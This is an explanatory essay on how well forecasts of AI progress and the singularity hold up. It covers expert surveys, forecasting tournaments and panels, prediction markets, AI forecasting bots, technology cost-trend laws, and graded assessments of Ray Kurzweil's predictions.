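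Even so, an error of 28 years on mathematics is too large to dismiss. Averaging many people's guesses cancels mistakes that differ between them, but not a mistake that most of them share. Nearly everyone seems to have assumed that original mathematics would be among the last things machines learned to do.

### What a survey measures

The AI Impacts *FAQ* calls the predictions in its surveys inconsistent and unreliable, and says that people should treat them as rough estimates. It points out that individual researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, although their combined judgment could still be good. It also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the surveys, but the errors on mathematics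 show that well-informed people can be wrong as a group.

The surveys collect opinion, although AI Impacts does so by a careful and public method. The respondents are experts on AI, but few have studied how to forecast it. Only 10% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes and doesn't require respondents to explain their reasoning. Nobody scores their forecasts afterwards, as organizers of forecasting tournaments do.

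Their method makes the surveys good evidence of what AI researchers think. Readers can use them to refute a claim that no serious researcher expects human-level AI this century, or that all of them expect it within five years. The surveys also show changes in opinion that someone relying on a few prominent interviews might miss or exaggerate.

A poll without such a method is hard to interpret even for this purpose. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% said that AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. That is much sooner than 2042, but the definition is easier to meet than HLMI and the poll came almost two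 years later. With so few respondents, the figures could be off by eight to ten percentage points by chance alone. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Since 52% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must have said so while also saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

A larger sample reduces the margin of error only in the estimate of what researchers think. The AI Impacts survey had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, which narrowed the uncertainty band around its combined forecast curve. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower band does not indicate growing agreement, because the individual forecasts had not converged.

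## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, unlike in a survey, the organizers score the answers, so they can learn who forecasts well and give those people's forecasts more weight. The method works best when the outcomes are known within a year or two, which makes it hard to apply to the singularity.

### How a tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, the organizers write questions, such as whether a government will fall before a certain date, and fix the criteria for resolving them. Forecasters give probabilities and can revise them as news comes in. When a question resolves, the organizers score everyone's forecasts, and after enough questions they can rank the forecasters. They also combine the probabilities into a crowd forecast, for example by taking the median.

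The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, had teams compete on 100 to 150 geopolitical questions a year. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited talented amateurs and called those with the best records superforecasters.

The project also assigned people at random to different ways of forecasting, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes two of them. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and update them as often as they like. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. The best polls, combined with the best ways of averaging the answers, were often at least as accurate as markets, which economists often prefer. *Crowd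 Prediction Systems* (2024) found that polls and markets were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and that small crowds of these forecasters did best under either system.

Markets also work less well for distant events because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the singularity comes by the end of 2045, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Even someone certain of the outcome should pay only about 40 cents for it today, so the price would be well below the probability traders assign to the event unless the market paid interest on their stakes. Metaculus avoids this problem by running a prediction poll, in which forecasters compete for points. This makes it as easy to ask about 2045 as about next month, but nobody can check the forecasts until the question resolves, just as with a market.

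### How far ahead the skill reaches

Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which real events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Nobody has tested whether this fivefold advantage holds beyond a year or so. If it did, superforecasters would do as well at 25 years as ordinary forecasters do at five, but that may not be worth much, because expert accuracy in Tetlock's earlier project had already fallen toward chance at three to five years.

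Forecasts don't become unreliable at a fixed distance into the future, since some things, such as population, are easier to predict ten years ahead than an election is at six months. But people earn the title of superforecaster by predicting events up to about two years ahead. Using their forecasts for 2050 or 2100 means assuming that the same skill works at a range where nobody has measured it.

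### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a tournament partly to test that assumption. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about events as distant as 2100. They worked through four stages, and the institute rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

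By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the outcomes on four measures of that progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
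| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models drove all four outcomes, so the outcomes aren't independent evidence. If we treat them as a single surprise, they favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of only two to four, compared with about 65 if they were independent.

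By contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

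The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of the subject. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a participant at the tournament's 3rd percentile.

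The typical participant did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of the forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks. Still, this tournament gives little support for relying on expert judgment over a simple trend line.

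### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

The participants also estimated risks to humanity by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

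Forecasters' accuracy so far does not settle this disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

The tournament's most important result for singularity forecasts is that the people who were right about benchmarks and hydrogen prices didn't converge on one view of the long-run future. Nobody has a track record on events like the singularity, so the usual case for trusting a forecaster about it is that they've been right about other things. If the accurate forecasters had agreed, that would at least have been a reason to take their view seriously. Because they didn't, a reader can't use these results to choose between someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who dismisses it.

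The analysis could easily have missed a weak correlation, because it used only 38 questions and the superforecasters and experts were so close in accuracy. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate forecasters share a belief, and the best short-range forecasters could all be wrong about 2100. Only long-range questions can show whether short-range skill extends to long-range forecasts, and the institute plans to compare accuracy at 2024, 2030 and 2050.

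The makeup of the expert group is also a reason to be careful with the long-range numbers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The expert median may therefore be higher than a more typical group of experts would give.

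The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds (such as "1 in 1,000") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

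### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute has since set up a panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it publicly launched in November 2025. Its 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer a new set of questions roughly every month and will continue to do so through 2028. They also explain their reasoning, unlike researchers who answer a 15-minute survey, and many of the questions resolve soon enough for the institute to score the answers.

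LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. The 277 experts who answered that round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, so the median expert's view of AI may differ from the median AI researcher's.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that most of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. It also attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. A single expert's range of dates therefore leaves out about half the variation.

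Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with what happened. The table gives his main examples. For the first two measures, it shows his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by more.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
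| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

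The panel's 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 also now looks low, because OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts did so less. Superforecasters had also forecast AI less accurately than experts in the 2022 tournament. Expertise seems to help with short-range questions about AI, even if it doesn't help much with short-range questions in general.

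These five misses have much the same cause, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last. Todd says he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, and the faster trend continued. He also thinks he misread benchmark scores, which tend to rise slowly at first and then quickly. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so the later gains were hard to foresee from low scores.

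He chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of his examples are benchmarks, where AI did unusually well. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The panel's first year shows that its members were too cautious about AI's performance on tests, but it is much weaker evidence that they were too cautious about superintelligence, because AI can improve faster than expected for a year without leading to an intelligence explosion.

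Panels that run for years also show how people respond to surprises. Most surveys use different people each time, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has changed their mind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes how the institute asked panelists in its eighth round to revisit a question from the summer of 2025, the first time it had gathered updates of this kind.

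### A million forecasts

A team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. *The knowability of the future*, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, but the detailed results matter more for long-range forecasting.

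The probabilities were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts improved after that mainly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

But a forecast made early in a contract's life may still be short-range. A quarter of the way through a two-month contract, the outcome is only about six weeks away. Gilead also told Globes, in *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, that forecasts get worse the further away the event is. A crowd can still be well calibrated about distant events by staying close to base rates, but the singularity has no agreed base rate.

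The results also varied by subject. The overall average mostly reflects sport and economics, which made up about 80% of the questions. On security questions, events that the platforms gave a 75% chance happened only about 63% of the time. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms also overestimated the chances of events involving technology and underestimated those involving elections.

The error on technology is in the opposite direction from the errors in the other evidence, where forecasters expected too little from AI. This may be because many of the technology questions were about whether a company would launch something by a deadline, and companies are often late. Questions in the tournament and the panel were mostly about how well AI would perform. Whatever the reason, applying a single correction to every technology forecast would make some of them worse.

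Large markets can also reflect the views of fewer people than their trading volume suggests. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that trades of more than 10,000 contracts made up 0.15% of all trades on Kalshi but about 15% of the volume. Before Israel's election, Gilead warned that a few thousand dollars could move prices in a market on the next prime minister, even though the market's total turnover was about $49 million.

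### AI forecasters

AI systems now do about as well as top human forecasters on short-range questions. In September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. Wilson reports that in Metaculus' separate comparison of professionals and bots, the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

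The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. *The copier line* checked 527 entries on the benchmark's market questions and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

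That weakens the argument based on market questions, but it doesn't explain the bots' results against professionals in the Metaculus comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, plausibly attributes their success to their ability to do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. One bot read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

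More research helps when the answer depends on published facts, but it helps less with a question about the 2040s, because most of the relevant facts don't exist yet. The questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament all resolved within about five months. An AI that matches superforecasters on such questions is as untested as they are on long-range ones, so its date for the singularity deserves no more trust than theirs.

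### Questions nobody can resolve soon

Researchers have proposed several ways to reward good forecasts before the answer is known. The research plan *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls for a new generation of tournaments that would ask about human survival while still holding forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy.

**Reciprocal scoring** pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Suppose two groups separately estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2050, and each person's payment depends on how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to reason carefully, the best strategy is to reason carefully too. The organizers can pay people as soon as both groups have answered. A related method, surrogate scoring, uses other people's predictions to estimate how accurate each forecaster is. *Predicting the replicability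 of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a project that used surrogate scoring to pay forecasters before anyone knew which findings would replicate.

Reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. An AI researcher who privately expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2026 would have scored best in December 2024 by answering 2054, the median in that month's survey. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk, but accuracy on real events had no clear link to those estimates. Whom to trust on these risks therefore depends on which measure is used. People with unusual views may find it harder to guess what everyone else thinks, whether or not their own views are right.

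**Conditional questions** ask how a forecast would change if something else happened first. Suppose Ada gives a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2040. She says she would raise this to 30% if AI had doubled the pace of AI research by 2030, and lower it to 5% if it hadn't. For these numbers to be consistent, she must give the doubling a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. In 2030, others can check whether she changes her forecast as she said she would.

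They still can't check whether 30% was the right number. If the doubling doesn't happen, they never will be able to, because nobody can score a forecast whose condition wasn't met. Ada's numbers also don't show that faster research would cause an explosion, since both might result from something else, such as a surge in investment.

Markets can produce conditional forecasts too. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes pilot markets in which traders priced combinations of two outcomes, and proposes similar markets for greenhouse gas levels and global temperature. Dividing the price of a combination by the total price of all combinations with the same gas level gives the chance of that temperature at that gas level. Weather and climate scientists learned the format quickly, but a market lasting decades would tie up traders' money.

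Conditional questions can also help people find out why they disagree. In one project, 22 people with opposing views on AI risk looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. With a gap that wide, even good evidence won't bring the two sides together quickly. An event ten times as likely on the worried group's view as on the skeptics' should move a skeptic from 0.12% to only about 1.2%.

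**Early indicators** are nearer-term events whose outcomes should differ depending on which long-range view is right. The fourth round of LEAP, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, was designed around the view that AI will speed up its own development until its capabilities explode. Its questions covered AI research, hiring and data center construction, among other topics.

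An indicator is useful only if the two sides expect different results. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so most of those outcomes won't favor either side. Superforecasters and experts did disagree about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, with superforecasters giving it a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one.

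## Extrapolating technology trends, and Ray Kurzweil's record

Forecasts that extend a trend have a fairly good record. When consultants graded old technology forecasts, these succeeded more often than experts' forecasts, and in the 2022 existential risk tournament, the participants' combined forecasts were no more accurate than a trend line. Extending a trend doesn't require knowing which inventions will keep it going, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 starts from the falling cost of computation, but he reaches that date only by adding assumptions that need their own evidence.

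### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = C₀e^(−at)

C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since then, and a is the rate of improvement.

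In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that cost depends on experience. Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total number of units ever made lowers the cost of a unit by the same percentage:

cost = C₁x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how quickly producers learn. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost per unit by about 20%.

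If Moore's law explains falling costs, solar panels get cheaper over time whatever anyone does. If Wright's law does, they get cheaper because people make more of them, and a government can speed this up by buying more. But the laws are hard to tell apart in historical data. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls 20% every three years, as it would under Moore's law.

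Wright's law also gives no date until someone forecasts production. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed the law almost perfectly, and projects a fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040 if the payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. The forecaster must also decide whose production counts. *The structure of technological learning* shows that projections for equipment that makes hydrogen from water can differ materially at the same learning rate, depending on how much producers in different regions learn from each other.

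### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the two laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each equation to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They performed similarly because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the technology being forecast matters more than the choice of equation. A close fit to past data is poor evidence that a curve will predict the future. One formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it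 from the comparison.

A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law. It adds that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two laws is therefore not independent confirmation of a forecast.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Jing Meng of University College London and three colleagues, checked two sets of cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One set came from earlier forecasts by experts, and the other from trend models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, run as of past dates. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, partly because experts tended to give narrower ranges. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost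 forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology. The study covers only six related technologies over at most ten years, and it warns against concluding that models generally beat experts. Expert judgment may also be the only option for a new technology with no cost data, and nobody has a cost series for human-level AI.

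### How wide the error band should be

A trend line gives a single value for each future year, but a useful forecast also needs a range. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived one from a simple model called a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average amount μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so a shock that raises the cost in one year also raises the expected cost in every later year.

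Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m years of data and predicts τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the τ years, which contributes σ²τ²/m. The total is

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

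For solar modules, σ is roughly 0.15. With 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the bracketed term is 20 + 20 = 40, so the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the cost is 0.15 × √40, or about 0.95. Since e^0.95 is about 2.6, the actual cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.6 of the forecast. For a forecast 40 years ahead from the same data, the factor is 5.2, and most of the variance comes from error in estimating the trend.

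Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. One reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the factor in the 20-year example from 2.6 to about 3.6.

People who forecast a singularity care more about when a technology will reach a given cost than about its cost in a given year. Dividing the error in the logarithm of cost by the yearly rate of improvement gives the approximate error in years. The table applies the corrected formula to three technologies, using the trends and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured and again assuming 20 years of data and a 20-year forecast.

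| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | σ | Error in cost | Error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 3.6 | 13 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 7.8 | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | Factor of about 1,200 | 8 years |

A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the cost of transistors by a factor of eight and still predict when they reach a given price to within four years. This helps explain why computing forecasts have done better than most. It also means that someone who extrapolates the cost of computation 20 years ahead has a decent chance of predicting when it will reach a given level to within several years, as long as the trend continues.

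That condition matters because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear power, which became more expensive. Their sample includes some technologies whose trends changed, so the error bands allow for ordinary breaks. But they found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years, and they limited their main analysis to 20 years ahead because data for longer horizons were scarce. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts the singularity for 2045, 40 years ahead.

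### All information technology

Kurzweil calls his central idea the law of accelerating returns. In its basic form, the law is that measures of information technology, such as how much computation a dollar buys, follow predictable exponential curves. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, traces the curve for computation back to the 1890 US census and argues that it continued smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. He applies the same law to wireless communication, the internet, brain scanning and gene sequencing. He says growth is exponential because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, and because storing or processing a bit takes very few resources.

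The hindcasting studies support part of this, since many technologies do improve exponentially and computing has done so unusually quickly. But Nagy and colleagues found that the shape of the curve isn't special to information technologies. Beer and gas pipelines also improved exponentially, only more slowly. Kurzweil describes the growth in genetic data as "perfectly exponential", yet sequencing costs were by far the noisiest of the 53 series that Farmer and Lafond tested.

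Kurzweil also extends the law to medicine, arguing that biology became an information technology once scientists could read the genome. His forecasts there have done badly. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year per year, so anyone who survived until then could expect to live indefinitely. The software engineer Dan Luu points out that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the US and 0.3 worldwide, and that its growth was steady or slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for gaining more than a year per year to 2029.

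Sequencing a genome is an information problem, but keeping someone alive also depends on clinical trials, surgery and how bodies age. What counts as an information technology is also flexible. Kurzweil writes that razors don't follow the law because they "are not (yet) an information technology". If failing to improve exponentially shows that a technology wasn't an information technology, no evidence can count against the law.

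### Faster than exponential

Kurzweil also claims that the growth of computing is speeding up, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that support this, having found faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

Luu argues that Kurzweil got his accelerating curve for chips by adding one pre-silicon data point to a series of silicon ones. The older technology had improved at a different rate, so a single curve fitted through all the points bends upward. Chips did briefly improve faster than Moore's law when Kurzweil was writing, because chipmakers were racing to beat an industry roadmap. But according to Luu, semiconductor engineers widely expected this faster pace to end, and expected that making transistors smaller would soon stop bringing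 the usual gains in speed. Even undergraduate courses taught this at the time. Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve and missed what was already known about the mechanism behind it.

The date of 2045 depends heavily on this step. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation, which begins with the claim that by the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. In the book, he expects the same money to buy 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. That is a billionfold improvement in about 13 years, or 30 doublings at a rate of roughly one every five months. If the doubling time were one year, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until the early 2060s, and if it were two years, not until the early 2090s.

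### From computation to intelligence

Kurzweil estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. If $1,000 buys that much computing power in the mid-2040s, and people spend $1 trillion a year on computing, the computers made each year will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. He considers this change profound enough to call it the singularity.

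The cost data don't show that a billion is the right threshold. AI Impacts describes the date as largely an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much computation would greatly disrupt society. If Kurzweil had chosen a million instead, the singularity would need ten fewer doublings. On his accelerating curve, it would come only about four years earlier, so he can be confident about the date even if he is unsure of the threshold. It would come ten years earlier if each doubling took one year, and twenty years earlier if each took two.

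For 2029, Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing well enough for judges to take it for a person. This requires suitable software as well as enough hardware, and he expected researchers to get the software by working out how the brain does it, helped by exponential improvements in brain scanning. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do this. Sharper scans also don't necessarily bring a proportional gain in understanding.

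Cheap computation turned out to be essential to modern AI, and Kurzweil deserves credit for seeing its importance early. But a forecast of its price gives only the date when enough hardware will be affordable, so forecasters need other evidence to estimate how long the software will take.

### Do exponential trends become S-curves?

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that nothing in a finite world grows exponentially forever. Growth typically follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off near a ceiling. The usual equation for such a curve is

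x = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time when x reaches half of L.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. When a technology's performance reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it started on, a gap that is easy to miss in noisy data. If performance initially doubled every two years, it will climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling in about six years, and by then its percentage growth rate will have halved. A forecaster can therefore have decades of apparently exponential data and very little warning that exponential growth is about to end.

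Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one approaches its limits, the pressure to improve leads researchers to develop another. Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and transistors to integrated circuits, which he counts as the fifth technology in the series. He expects three-dimensional chips to come next. He accepts that computing has ultimate physical limits, but calculates that it won't reach them until late this century.

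This is a reasonable description of the past. *The real cost of sequencing* likewise describes the long exponential trends in computer hardware as the sum of many S-curves. Modis's objection therefore can't show that computing will stall when engineers can no longer shrink transistors.

But Kurzweil's forecast requires the next technology to arrive on time and improve at least as fast as the last one, and the historical pattern can't guarantee this. The five successive computing technologies give four successful transitions, from which Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of another at 5/6, or 83%. That may be too high, since people study computing as an example of long exponential growth precisely because its transitions succeeded.

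Progress has also required more and more money. *The real cost of sequencing* cites a rule that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, which would make a factory 32 times as expensive after 20 years. Companies will keep paying only while better chips earn enough to justify the expense. The industry also used Moore's law to plan its research, so the trend was partly a target that companies worked to meet.

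### Kurzweil's predictions, graded

Kurzweil has published far more checkable predictions than most futurists. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, has separate chapters describing life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He argues that his record on these predictions shows that the law of accelerating returns works.

In early 2010, after a blogger suggested that seven of his predictions for 2009 were wrong, Kurzweil replied that 102 of 108 were correct or "essentially correct", IEEE Spectrum reported. That October he published a detailed review, this time of 147 predictions. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. His often-quoted 86% accuracy rate combines the first two groups.

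Stuart Armstrong, who coauthored the analysis of 95 dated AI predictions, wanted more independent grades. He split the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on Less Wrong and a Reddit forum for futurology. Nine people graded statements on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", each working through them in a different random order. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports their results and those of a second group recruited through another site. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

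| Grader | Predictions graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | The same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | Not given |

("Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false". The remaining predictions were partially correct or too unclear to grade.)

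Luu's 7% comes from grading a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, not the set of 147. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited the Wikipedia list in an article repeating the 86% figure. The difference between 7% and 42% may therefore come as much from the choice of predictions as from stricter grading.

The first four rows are easier to compare because they all concern the 1999 book's predictions for 2009. Leniency about dates explains little of the gap between the scores. Kurzweil rated predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a few years, and without these his score would still be 78%. Most of the disagreement is about what the predictions meant and what the world was like in 2009.

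### Three predictions and their graders

Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by speaking to a computer, and that speech recognition would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. He graded this as partially correct because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. Armstrong, who graded ten predictions himself before recruiting volunteers, marked it false because people still mostly typed and the software made more errors than human transcribers. Kurzweil agreed that dictation did not account for most text. A popular app doesn't make that claim partly true, though it may show that the technology was advancing. Grades like this one helped Kurzweil count only three predictions as wrong, though they didn't raise his 86% accuracy figure.

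Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a local network he called a "body LAN". He graded this as essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a laptop and a printer, and noted that many such devices contain more than one computer. He added that multi-core processors would soon take the total past twelve, which means counting each core as a computer. Few readers in 1999 would have understood the prediction that way. IEEE Spectrum accepted any device with a microprocessor as a computer, but still asked how many people carried a dozen and how many of the devices were networked.

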